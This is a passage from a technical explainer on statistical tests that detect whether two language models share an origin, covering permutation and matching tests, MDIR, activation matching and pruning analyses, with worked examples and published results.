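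Suppose the two models are independent. Model 1's starting values were equally likely to be in any order, and training from a different order would have produced the same finished units in that order. So every order of the finished units was equally likely. The order in the released file is one random draw from these, and each shuffled copy is another. Because model 2 is independent of the order in model 1, its similarity to the released file has the same distribution as its similarity to each copy. The released file's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 scores. With 99 copies, it ranks first with probability 1/100 and in the top five with probability 5/100, as a p-value requires.

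The argument requires only that the released file and its shuffled copies be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of the released file and any copy would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The copies don't need to be independent of one another, and they aren't, because they all contain the same trained units.

The proof assumes nothing about how model 2 was made except that it is independent of model 1. The false positive rate stays the same even if model 2's developer used an unusual training method, kept it secret or lied about it. A company that knows how it trained its own model can therefore test other companies' models without relying on their word. However, a dishonest developer can still reduce the test's power by reordering a copied model before releasing it.

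The proof relies on the honesty of whoever supplies model 1. An accuser could take an unrelated model and reorder its units to match the units they most resemble in model 2. The test would then falsely indicate that the models are related. An examiner can rule this out by using a file of model 1 that demonstrably predates model 2.

### The cost of small p-values

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), which occurs when the released model's statistic is more extreme than those of all T copies. With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however similar the two models are. To reach one in a million, the tester would need to compute the statistic for 999,999 copies. This takes a lot of computing if the statistic uses all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model.

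A minimum p-value of 0.01 is a problem when someone compares many models. Among 100 independent pairs, one would reach it by chance on average, and that pair would get the same p-value as a pair in which one model is a direct copy of the other. An examiner who tests 210 pairs and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive could divide 0.05 by 210, for a threshold of about 0.00024. Reaching it would take at least 4,199 shuffled copies for each pair.

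### Dropout

The simple version of the proof does not hold for some training methods. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step so that the model does not depend too heavily on any of them. The fixed procedure A includes the dropout masks, which list the units to switch off.

Suppose the masks switch off position 7 at step 1,000. If we move the unit that started at position 7 to position 12, it will stay on at that step, and a different unit will be off. Training from the reordered starting values then produces a different model instead of the same model with its units reordered, so training no longer commutes with reordering.

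Zhu and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem in which the masks are random. This version requires only that shuffling the starting values shuffles the probabilities of the possible finished models in the same way. Ordinary dropout satisfies this because it treats all positions alike. However, model 2 must also be independent of model 1's masks. If two developers used the same seed for dropout, their programs could switch off the same positions at the same steps, which might link the orders of their models' units even though the starting values were separate. This matters little for recent language models, since developers typically no longer use dropout to train them.

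### Why raw distance misleads and ranked distance works

The theorem holds for any statistic, so the choice of statistic affects only the test's power. One obvious candidate is the distance between the two models' weights, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences in each layer, added up across layers. Zhu and colleagues negate this distance so that a higher value means greater similarity. Earlier researchers had rejected the distance as a test of origin because some related pairs were further apart than unrelated ones.

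A small example shows how this happens and why the permutation test corrects it. Suppose model 1 has three hidden units with one weight each, (1, 2, 4). A model derived from it by further training has larger weights, (2.2, 4.6, 7.8). An unrelated model has (2, 2, 1). The table gives the squared distance from every ordering of model 1's units to each of the other two models.

| Order of model 1 | Squared distance to derived model | Squared distance to unrelated model |
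|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4), as released | 22.64 | 10 |
| (2, 1, 4) | 27.44 | 10 |
| (1, 4, 2) | 35.44 | 6 |
| (2, 4, 1) | 46.64 | 4 |
| (4, 1, 2) | 49.84 | 6 |
| (4, 2, 1) | 56.24 | 4 |

Ranking the six orders of model 1 by distance correctly identifies its descendant. The released order is the closest of the six to the descendant and ties for the furthest from the unrelated model. The raw distances alone would suggest the wrong relative, because the released model 1 is 22.64 from its descendant and only 10 from the unrelated model.

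The reason lies in how a squared distance breaks up:

‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

Shuffling *a* doesn't change the length of *a* or *b*, so within one layer the copies can differ only in the last term, which measures how well the large and small weights of the two models line up. If the weights grow or shrink overall, the original and all its copies are affected equally. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their test works because it effectively standardizes the raw distances in this way.

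### Matching the hidden units

To get much smaller p-values, Zhu and colleagues use a statistic whose distribution for independent models is known in advance, so they don't need shuffled copies. They take the up matrix U from the same block of both models and calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units per block, so this gives about 121 million similarities. A standard algorithm then pairs the units of the two models one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

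The result is a list of partners, which is 1, 2, 3 and so on for an exact copy. If the models are independent, every list is equally likely, because shuffling the units of model 1 would shuffle the list in the same way, and every order of the units was equally likely.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the list is to the original order. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between *i* and the place of its partner, and there are *h* units, then

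ρ = 1 − 6Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

The correlation is 1 for an unchanged order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for a random one. To turn it into a p-value, Zhu and colleagues calculate

*t* = ρ√((*h* − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and look up the probability that a *t*-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds this value.

Suppose there are six units and the algorithm returns the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, with one neighbouring pair swapped. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum of squares is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. Of the 720 possible lists, only the unchanged list and the five with a single swap of neighbours reach 0.943 or more, so the exact p-value is 6/720, or 0.0083. The formula gives *t* = 5.66 and a p-value of about 0.0024, less than a third of the exact value. If all six units were in their original places, the exact p-value would be 1/720, but the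 formula would give 0.

The approximation is much better with thousands of units, at least for ordinary p-values such as 0.01 or 0.5. It remains doubtful for extremely small ones, so values such as 10⁻¹⁹⁰ are not accurate probabilities, although the true ones are certainly tiny. An examiner who needs a guaranteed p-value could generate a million random orders of 11,008 numbers and count how many have a correlation at least as high as the observed one. This requires no model weights and little computation, but it again limits how small the p-value can be, here to about one in a million.

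With 11,008 units, even a weak trace of the original order is enough for detection. A correlation of 0.05 has a p-value below one in ten million. The matching also tolerates a lot of further training. Two random lists as long as the rows of U in Llama 2 7B typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and even the best of 11,008 random candidates would reach only about 0.07. So if fine-tuning changed a unit so much that the cosine between its new row and its original row fell to 0.2, the algorithm should still find the right partner.

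Zhu and colleagues also use a version of the test that compares the hidden units' activations instead of their weights. They run both models on sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, record the activations of every hidden unit, and match the units by these values. The p-value is valid for any choice of input, so the inputs do not have to be meaningful text.

### Combining the blocks

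Each block produces its own p-value. Multiplying these together would exaggerate the evidence, because a product of many numbers below 1 is always small. Three p-values of 0.5 are what one would expect from unrelated models, yet their product is 0.125. Fisher's method takes this into account. For L independent p-values it calculates

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L).

If the null hypothesis is true, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the probability of a value at least as large as X.

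Suppose three blocks have p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20. Their product is 0.0008, and X = −2 ln 0.0008 = 14.26. For three p-values with product *q*, the chi-squared probability is

*q*(1 + (−ln *q*) + (−ln *q*)²/2) = 0.0008 × (1 + 7.13 + 25.43) ≈ 0.027.

The combined result is stronger evidence than any of the three blocks alone, but much weaker than a p-value of 0.0008 would be. The same formula combines three p-values of 0.5 into 0.66.

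The method requires the p-values to be independent when the models are independent. Zhu and colleagues prove this for p-values from different blocks, using the fact that the hidden units in one block can be reordered without affecting any other block. The proof does not extend to different matrices within a block. The gate and up matrices, for instance, share hidden units, so an accidental match in one may recur in the other. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues did not combine the p-values for the individual parts of StripedHyena-Nous 7B.

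A small combined p-value can come from a single copied block. If one block out of 32 had a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ and the other 31 contributed the average amount expected by chance, the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹. That is strong evidence that the models share something, but only the p-values for individual blocks would show that the evidence came from one block.

### Results for 210 pairs of models

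Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. According to the models' documentation, 69 of the pairs are related, and the tests detected all of them. For each related pair, the weight distance gave a p-value of 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 shuffled copies. The two matching tests gave p-values of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, shown as ε in the table below.

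The output comparison in which Code Llama looked less related to Llama 2 than Amber did used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, with their average M:

½Σ P ln(P/M) + ½Σ Q ln(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B and eight other models, from the most similar outputs to the least. It gives the logarithm of each divergence, so a more negative number means more similar outputs.

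| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Output divergence (log) | p-value, weight distance | p-value, up matrix | p-value, hidden-unit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
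| Orca 2 7B | Yes | −10.34 | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Output divergence has problems beyond Code Llama. A threshold loose enough to include all four relatives would also include three of the four unrelated models. The permutation test made weight distance usable, but it can't do the same for output divergence, because shuffling the hidden units leaves the outputs unchanged. Every shuffled copy ties with the original, so the random tie-break alone determines the p-value.

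Llemma is the hardest case among the related models in the table because its developers continued training for longest. Zhu and colleagues put the additional training since Llama 2 at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of what Llama 2 received, while Tang and colleagues give 700 billion. HuRef's score for the same pair had dropped to 0.016, but both matching tests still returned ε. Training of this length evidently changes the weights a great deal without changing the units' positions.

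The published counts of models are slightly inconsistent. In the ICML version of Zhu and colleagues' paper, the introduction mentions 12 fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine independently trained models, while a later section counts six base models and six separate families. Six families with 21 members cannot produce 69 related pairs. The total works if the Llama 2 family has 12 members including Llama 2 itself, which gives 66 pairs, and the other nine models contain three related pairs. That would mean at least seven separate origins. The discrepancy doesn't affect the p-values, but it does affect how much the experiment can show.

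By this count, 66 of the 69 successful detections come from the Llama 2 family, so the experiment is good evidence that the tests can recognize ordinary fine-tunes of Llama 2 and weaker evidence about other families. Of the 141 unrelated pairs, 108 pair a Llama 2 family model with one from outside the family, so they overlap much as TrFP's unrelated pairs did. But here the false positive rate follows from the theorem, and the experiment only had to confirm that the real models didn't violate the theorem's assumptions. The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

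Zhu and colleagues also examined Miqu-70B, a leaked model that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed was his company's. The up-matrix test returned ε for Miqu-70B and Llama 2 70B, so the two share an origin. Against Llama 2 70B, the same test gave 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin 70B. Llama 3.1 70B is a useful control because it has the same developer and architecture as Llama 2 70B, so a test that reacted to a shared design or a developer's habits might have linked them.

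### Matrix-driven p-values

Another weight test claims p-values on the basis of a different symmetry. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the two models' token embeddings, each a list of *n* numbers. Their method, MDIR, was originally called Matrix-Driven Instant Review. It uses only tokens that occur in both vocabularies, and it works in four steps:

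1. Find the rotation (possibly with a reflection) Ũ that brings one model's embeddings as close as possible to the other's.
2. Find the reordering P of the *n* coordinates that is closest to Ũ.
3. Add up the entries of Ũ in the positions where P has a 1. This sum, *c*, equals *n* if Ũ is itself a reordering.
4. Calculate the bound p ≤ *n*! · exp(−*c*²/2).

Two independent models may arrange their tokens in similar ways, because both have learned from similar text. Some rotation will then line up the two arrangements quite well. But if each model's coordinate axes are random, this rotation should be random too and is unlikely to resemble a simple reordering of the axes. A derived model inherits its axes from the parent, so the rotation should be close to no change, or to a reordering if someone has shuffled the coordinates. The factor *n*! corrects for step 2 choosing the best of *n*! possible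 reorderings.

In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5 0.5B (*n* = 896) with zeros and continued training with a different tokenizer. For this *n*, the bound drops below 1 only when *c* exceeds about 102. After 1.64 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, and the test found no evidence of a shared origin. After 3.28 billion, *c* was 179.6, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and by the end of training, at 12.05 billion, it was 325.9. The new embeddings contained no values from the original ones, but they had to fit the remaining layers, which still used the original coordinates.

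On LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting related models, the method classified every case correctly, while HuRef reached 99.2% and REEF 89.2%. Any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same classifications. The method was also applied to the attention matrices of SOLAR 10.7B, an earlier and openly derived model from Upstage. It showed that the model consists of the first 24 and last 24 blocks of Mistral 7B, as its technical report states. Adding random noise to the embeddings did not hide a copy. With noise as large as the weights, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing, yet *c* remained above 99% of its maximum.

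The p-values that Zhang and Goldstein call rigorous rest on stronger assumptions than those of the permutation test. The rotation between independent models is completely random only if training commutes with every rotation of the coordinates, not just with every reordering. Adam and its variant AdamW, which are commonly used to train language models, adjust the step size for each coordinate separately. Reordering the coordinates only reorders these adjustments, so Zhu and colleagues' assumption holds exactly, but a rotation mixes the coordinates and changes the adjustments themselves. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that training with AdamW should still behave approximately as their theory requires.

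The bound is also approximate because the theory gives it only up to an unknown constant factor, which Zhang and Goldstein set to 1. A factor of a thousand would not change the conclusion drawn from a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, but it could matter for a borderline result, for instance when a developer has copied only a small part of a model.

We cannot check these p-values with shuffled copies. Step 2 searches through all reorderings, so shuffling one model's coordinates leaves *c* unchanged and every copy ties with the original. Any estimate of the false positive rate therefore has to rest on the assumption about rotations and on experiments with models known to be independent. The same search lets MDIR recognize a reordered copy, which the constrained tests miss.

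Zhang and Goldstein ran one such experiment with four small models, using two seeds and two sets of training data. Models with the same seed were clearly related even when trained on different data, while models with different seeds gave no significant p-values even when trained on the same data. The attention matrices of models with different seeds did share some block-like patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein attribute to similar features learned from the same data. The results fit the definition of independence by starting values, but four models of 291 million weights each are little evidence of how often the method would wrongly link two large ones.

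## Matching hidden activations when weights may have been rearranged

The exact tests require two models with the same architecture and depend on the order of the hidden units, which anyone can change without affecting a model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for the unconstrained setting, where architectures may differ and someone may have rearranged the weights to defeat the test. It compares what the hidden units compute, regardless of their order. Unlike the exact tests, it has no proof that its p-values are exact.

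### Matching the units twice

In a gated feed-forward layer, every hidden unit computes two numbers for each token: a gate value from its row of G and an up value from its row of U. The tester runs both models on the same text and records these numbers. Zhu and colleagues used passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each unit then has a long list of gate values and an equally long list of up values. The test has three steps:

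1. Pair the units of the two models one-to-one so that the total cosine similarity of their gate values is as high as possible.
2. Pair them again from scratch, using only the up values.
3. Measure how well the two pairings agree, using Spearman's rank correlation.

The correlation ρ has the same formula as before, except that *d*ᵢ is now the difference between the places of unit *i*'s two partners. The same *t*-distribution turns ρ into a number between 0 and 1, and Fisher's method combines these numbers across blocks. The earlier matching tests paired the units only once and compared the result with the fixed order 1, 2, 3 and so on. This test replaces that fixed order with the up pairing.

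Suppose someone copies a layer of four units and moves units 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The table shows the partners each original unit would get in this copy and in an unrelated model.

| Unit in original | Copy, by gate | Copy, by up | Unrelated, by gate | Unrelated, by up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

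The squared differences between the copy's list 3, 1, 4, 2 and the order 1, 2, 3, 4 add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Because of the reordering, the earlier test can't detect the copying. But the copy's gate and up pairings are identical, so their correlation with each other is 1. For the unrelated model, the squared differences between the two pairings add up to 12, so ρ is −0.2.

Reordering the original's units would move the rows of this table without changing any difference. Reordering the copy's units would rename the partners in both columns, but a unit with the same partner twice would still have a difference of zero. Real pairings don't agree perfectly, and renaming can change the size of the remaining differences, but this has little effect on the result with thousands of units. If 5% of 11,008 units had the same partner twice and the rest were paired at random, the correlation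 would be about 0.05, which is enough to give a p-value below one in ten million.

Comparing activations also defeats a disguise that would fool a comparison of weights. A copier can rotate the lists of *d* numbers that pass between blocks, replacing each list *x* with R*x*, and replace U with URᵀ to compensate. The rows of the new matrix look nothing like the old ones, but the up values are the same:

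(URᵀ)(R*x*) = U*x*.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo such rotations by finding the rotation that best aligned two models' matrices. This didn't work because the procedure found an alignment for independent models too.

They then disguised Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes with reordering, rotation and rescaling that left the outputs unchanged. When the three disguised models were compared with the original Llama 2 7B, the constrained matching tests gave p-values between 0.24 and 0.86, which unrelated models could also get. The activation-matching test gave p-values no higher than 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all three.

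### The conjecture

The test can recognize a reordered copy only if the copier reorders the gate and up rows in the same way. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that anyone who reorders the rows of G must generally do the same to the rows of U to preserve the layer's output. In the three-unit example at the start, reordering only G paired the gate values with the wrong up values and changed the output.

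They have not proved the conjecture, and the word "generally" in it allows for exceptions. If two units have identical gate rows, for instance, swapping those rows changes nothing. Such coincidences should be too rare in a trained model to affect the result. A harder problem is that nobody can list every change to a large model that preserves its outputs, so some may alter the two pairings differently without reordering anything.

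Multiplying all of U and all of D by −1 is one such change. The output stays the same because the two signs cancel. But this flips the sign of every up value, so a unit's true partner becomes the worst match instead of the best. The up pairing would then be wrong almost everywhere, even though the gate pairing would still be correct. Zhu and colleagues say their test withstands multiplication by a non-zero constant, but with the ordinary cosine this should hold only for positive constants. Using the absolute value of the cosine in the second step would fix the problem.

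### Why the result is not an exact p-value

The proof for the constrained tests uses the fact that, for independent models, every order of model 1's units is equally likely, so the position of each unit's partner is random. This doesn't determine whether the gate and up pairings agree, because reordering the units changes both pairings in the same way.

Two independent models could agree in both pairings if they learned similar units. For example, each might have a unit that responds to dates, with similar gate and up values. The test might pair these units both times, and enough such units would produce a false positive. The constrained tests avoid this error because the matching units would sit at unrelated positions in their layers.

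Shuffled copies can't supply a baseline either. If the tester shuffles whole units in model 1, ρ stays the same and every copy ties with the original. Shuffling only the gate rows would change ρ but separate gate and up rows that were trained together. Independent models have such trained pairs too, so the shuffled copies wouldn't represent them.

The false positive rate therefore has to be estimated from experiments. Zhu and colleagues ran the test on the 21 Llama-type models from their earlier experiment. All 69 related pairs had values of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, both for single blocks and for whole models.

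This is good evidence that thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01 give roughly the right false positive rates. But 141 pairs are too few to check a threshold of 10⁻⁶, because they would almost never produce a value that low by chance, even if the true rate were a hundred times higher. A value of 10⁻⁶ is still strong evidence of a relationship, but nobody has shown that independent models produce one only once in a million comparisons.

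### Two OLMo models with different seeds

Independently trained models should be most likely to learn similar units when they share an architecture and training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two such OLMo models from different starting weights, using the Dolma dataset in a different order for each. Because the models are independent, a low p-value would be a false positive.

| Training tokens | Activation matching | Up matrix | Hidden-unit values | Weight distance |
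|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.809 | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.443 | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 0.343 | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 |
| 18 billion | 0.027 | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the activation-matching test is valid even for two similarly trained models, but four p-values are too few to support this. All four come from one pair of models, so they aren't independent trials. Even if they were, one p-value below 0.05 out of four would be compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%.

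The values also fall from each checkpoint to the next. This could easily be chance, since four random numbers would be in descending order one time in 24. But we would also expect it if training on the same data gradually made the two models' units more alike. The experiment stops after 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 received and long before training would normally end.

The 141 independent pairs are somewhat reassuring, because they include fully trained models and their p-values are not generally low. But most of those models came from different developers and were trained on different data. Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, which share a developer, had a p-value of 0.049, though about seven of the 141 p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance. Testing several pairs of fully trained models that differ only in their random seeds would settle the question, but training them would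 be expensive.

### Layers of different widths

The test can compare models whose lists have different lengths *d*, because it uses only the values that the units compute. But it pairs units one to one, so both layers need the same number of hidden units *h*. Zhu and colleagues therefore add rows of zeros to the smaller layer. For example, they would add 6,144 rows to compare a layer of 8,192 units with one of 14,336.

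Some units in the larger layer then get a row of zeros as their partner. These pairings are all equally good, so the algorithm picks among them arbitrarily. If it picked in the same order both times, two unrelated layers would seem to agree. The block comparisons described below show no sign of this error, but an examiner could rule it out by leaving the added rows out of the correlation.

### Training a substitute layer

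Some models have no gate and up matrices to compare. GPT-2, for example, uses an ordinary feed-forward layer with two matrices and no gate. For such models, Zhu and colleagues train a gated layer to imitate the original one. They feed random inputs *x* to both and adjust the new layer's weights to minimize the average of

‖*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*)‖²,

where *f* is the original layer and *f̂* is its substitute. They do this for both models and then run the activation-matching test on the two substitutes.

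Surprisingly, this works even though the substitutes start from random values and inherit no weights from the models. Apparently the function a layer computes constrains the units of any gated layer trained to imitate it, so substitutes for two similar layers end up with similar units. The examiner has to draw separate starting values for the two substitutes, because their units might match just from sharing a seed.

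Zhu and colleagues trained substitutes for GPT models for 30,000 steps and compared only the first block of each pair:

| Pair | Related? | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT2_PMC, a fine-tune | Yes | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| GPT-2 and artgpt2tox | Yes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Yes | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| The original GPT and GPT-2 | No | 0.359 |
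| The original GPT and DistilGPT-2 | No | 0.770 |
| The original GPT and Llama 3.2 1B | No | 0.481 |

The gap between related and unrelated pairs is very large, but the table has only three unrelated pairs, all of which include the original GPT. Getting all three right would not be surprising even if the method wrongly linked half of all unrelated pairs. The results show that substitutes can reveal a relationship across ungated layers, but the false positive rate remains almost unknown.

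### Retraining a layer from scratch

Zhu and colleagues used the same technique to simulate someone trying to evade the test. They took Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, and replaced one of its feed-forward layers with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide. They trained the new layer for 10,000 steps to imitate the old one and compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama 2. They repeated this for each of the 32 blocks, leaving the other 31 unchanged.

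The summary of the experiment lists all 32 values as below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, but two are larger in the detailed results. Block 32 has a value of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and block 31 about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. The other thirty lie between about 10⁻³²³ and 10⁻⁶¹⁴. Training had largely failed in block 31, where the final error was 2.313, compared with 0.012 or less in every other block. A copier who used that layer would probably damage the model, and the test would still detect the relationship.

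When a layer is this wide, even weak agreement can produce a tiny p-value. With 22,016 rows, a p-value of 10⁻⁶¹⁴ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and the p-value for block 31 corresponds to about 0.07. Most units in the retrained layers probably didn't get the same partner twice, but enough did to make chance an implausible explanation.

The experiment also shows that a positive result can come from similar computation as well as from inherited weights. A retrained layer starts from fresh random numbers and learns only from the outputs of the layer it imitates, so the two are independent by the definition based on starting values, yet the test result is positive. The earlier argument for treating a distilled student as independent was that its teacher's outputs contain no information about the order of the teacher's hidden units. That argument applies to a permutation test but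 not to this test, which doesn't use the order.

In this experiment the verdict is still right for the model as a whole, since Vicuna inherited everything else from Llama 2. Ordinary distillation also gives a student much more freedom than the retrained layer had, because that layer had to reproduce another layer's outputs number by number in the same *d* coordinates. A student that imitates only a model's final answers can organize its internal layers differently, so its units are less likely to match.

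Zhu and colleagues argue that if some output-preserving change could fool the test, retraining from scratch would be as likely to find it as to find something close to the original weights. This is a guess about where training leads. They trained only for accurate imitation, but a copier could also train for a low match with the original. The experiment shows that the test still works after ordinary retraining of one layer at a time, but not that it resists a deliberate attack.

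### Tracing blocks through pruning

Because the test works on single layers, it can also show which parts of one model came from another. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by pruning the larger model. They counted a value below 10⁻⁴ in any of these 896 comparisons as a match. If independent blocks produce such values once in 10,000 comparisons, the expected number of false matches is 896 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.09.

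Each of the smaller model's 28 blocks matched exactly one block of the larger model, in the same order. The larger model's four unmatched blocks were 11, 17, 23 and 29, spaced six apart. The test had no information about the order of the blocks, so this regular pattern is further evidence that the matches are correct. The other 868 comparisons produced no false matches, even though blocks from related models might be expected to look somewhat alike.

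They repeated the analysis for four other pruned models:

| Pruned model | Source | Blocks matched | Threshold | Matching blocks in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 28 | 10⁻⁴ | All except 11, 17, 23, 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 16 | 10⁻⁴ | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31, 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1–32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 of 24 | 10⁻⁵ | 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 |
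| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B (depth-pruned) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 16 | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1–15, 32 |

Zhu and colleagues write that they identified the source of each layer in both Llama 3.2 models, but three blocks of the 1B model have no match. After block 6, Meta seems to have kept every third block of the larger model, since the matches are blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. If the pattern continued, the three unmatched blocks would have come from blocks 24, 27 and 30, which fit exactly between 21 and 31. If that is right, the test missed three real relationships, perhaps because pruning and later training had changed these blocks too much. So a block without a match may still come from the suspected source.

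The thresholds in the table range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹⁰. The choice of threshold makes little difference when the matches are this clear, but in a dispute the examiner should fix it before seeing the results.

The pairing can also suggest which hidden units were kept from the larger model. In the first block of Llama 3.2 3B, the partners of the 8,192 units were spread across all 14,336 units of the larger layer, so Meta evidently did not just keep the first 8,192. The individual pairings are less certain than this overall pattern, because the algorithm gives every unit a partner even when none fits well.

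### The components of StripedHyena

For StripedHyena-Nous 7B, the hybrid model that shares some layers with Mistral 7B, Zhu and colleagues did not use the activation-matching test. They applied the matching test for weights to individual matrices. These were the results for the embeddings and the first block:

| Component | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention query matrix | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
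| Attention key matrix | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention value matrix | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output matrix | 0.010 |
| Gate matrix | 0.517 |
| Up matrix | 0.716 |
| Down matrix | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The query and value matrices leave little doubt about a shared origin. The output matrix is borderline. Its p-value of 0.010 is above the threshold of about 0.006 needed to keep the overall false positive rate at 5% across eight comparisons.

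The feed-forward layer is puzzling because its down matrix shows a strong relationship and its gate and up matrices show none. Each hidden unit has weights in all three, so we would expect ordinary copying to leave traces in each. Perhaps the developers kept one matrix and retrained the others, but the p-values alone can't establish this.

The activation-matching test could help distinguish copied and reordered weights from fresh training. If someone had copied the gate and up matrices and reordered them together, the weight test would give unremarkable p-values like 0.517 and 0.716, but the activation test should give a tiny one. If both tests gave unremarkable p-values, fresh training would be the more likely explanation.

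### Mixture-of-experts models and later work

All of these experiments used models in which every token passes through the same feed-forward layer in each block. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward layers, called experts, in a block, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers sometimes build such a model by "upcycling", which means starting from the weights of a smaller ordinary model and continuing to train.

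Zhang and Goldstein detected two cases of upcycling with MDIR, which compares token embeddings. It linked Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to Qwen1.5 1.8B, and Qwen2-57B-A14B to Qwen2 7B. It also found links between generations of RWKV, a family of language models that aren't Transformers. Comparing embeddings doesn't require matching experts, but it can't show which experts came from the older model's feed-forward layers.

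The activation-matching test could in principle do this, since experts in many of these models are gated feed-forward layers. The tester could bypass the router, send the same inputs to every expert and compare each expert with every feed-forward layer of the suspected source. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. If both models have 32 blocks and the larger one has 64 experts in each, there are 65,536 comparisons, and a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would produce six or seven false matches by chance. A threshold of 10⁻⁷ would reduce the expected number to less than 0.01, but only if the test's values still behave like p-values at that level, and the 141 independent pairs are too few to show that.

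The activation-matching test has had few independent checks. Zhang and Goldstein also linked both pruned Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1 8B using a different method, which supports the overall finding but doesn't confirm the matches between individual blocks. They also report that the attention-matrix rearrangements their method tests for are extremely rare in practice and absent from every model in LeaFBench. So for most public models, the constrained tests may be enough when the architectures match, and the activation-matching test will be more useful for pruned or otherwise restructured models.

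When weights have not been disguised, comparing them can identify related models more reliably than comparing activations. Thakur and Khoury tested seven measures on GPT-2 models of known ancestry, though not the test by Zhu and colleagues. Three weight-based measures scored related pairs above unrelated pairs every time. The activation measure SVCCA did so 99% of the time, and CKA, the activation measure behind REEF, did so 86% of the time. A fourth weight-based measure, which compares the matrices' singular values, had been perfect on simpler networks but fell to 73% on GPT-2. A method that works on simpler networks may therefore fail on Transformers.

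The activation-matching test does not show which of two related models came first, but other researchers have worked on this question. *Witness Overlap* (2026) says that an independence test can identify a family of related models, and a separate method must then work out the relationships within it. One such method, MoTHer, connects models whose weights are close together and uses changes in the number of extreme weights to decide which is the parent. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the papers on MoTHer and a similar project, Model Atlas, acknowledge that undocumented merges and distillation can make their reconstructions fail.

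## Traces of the random starting values in finished models

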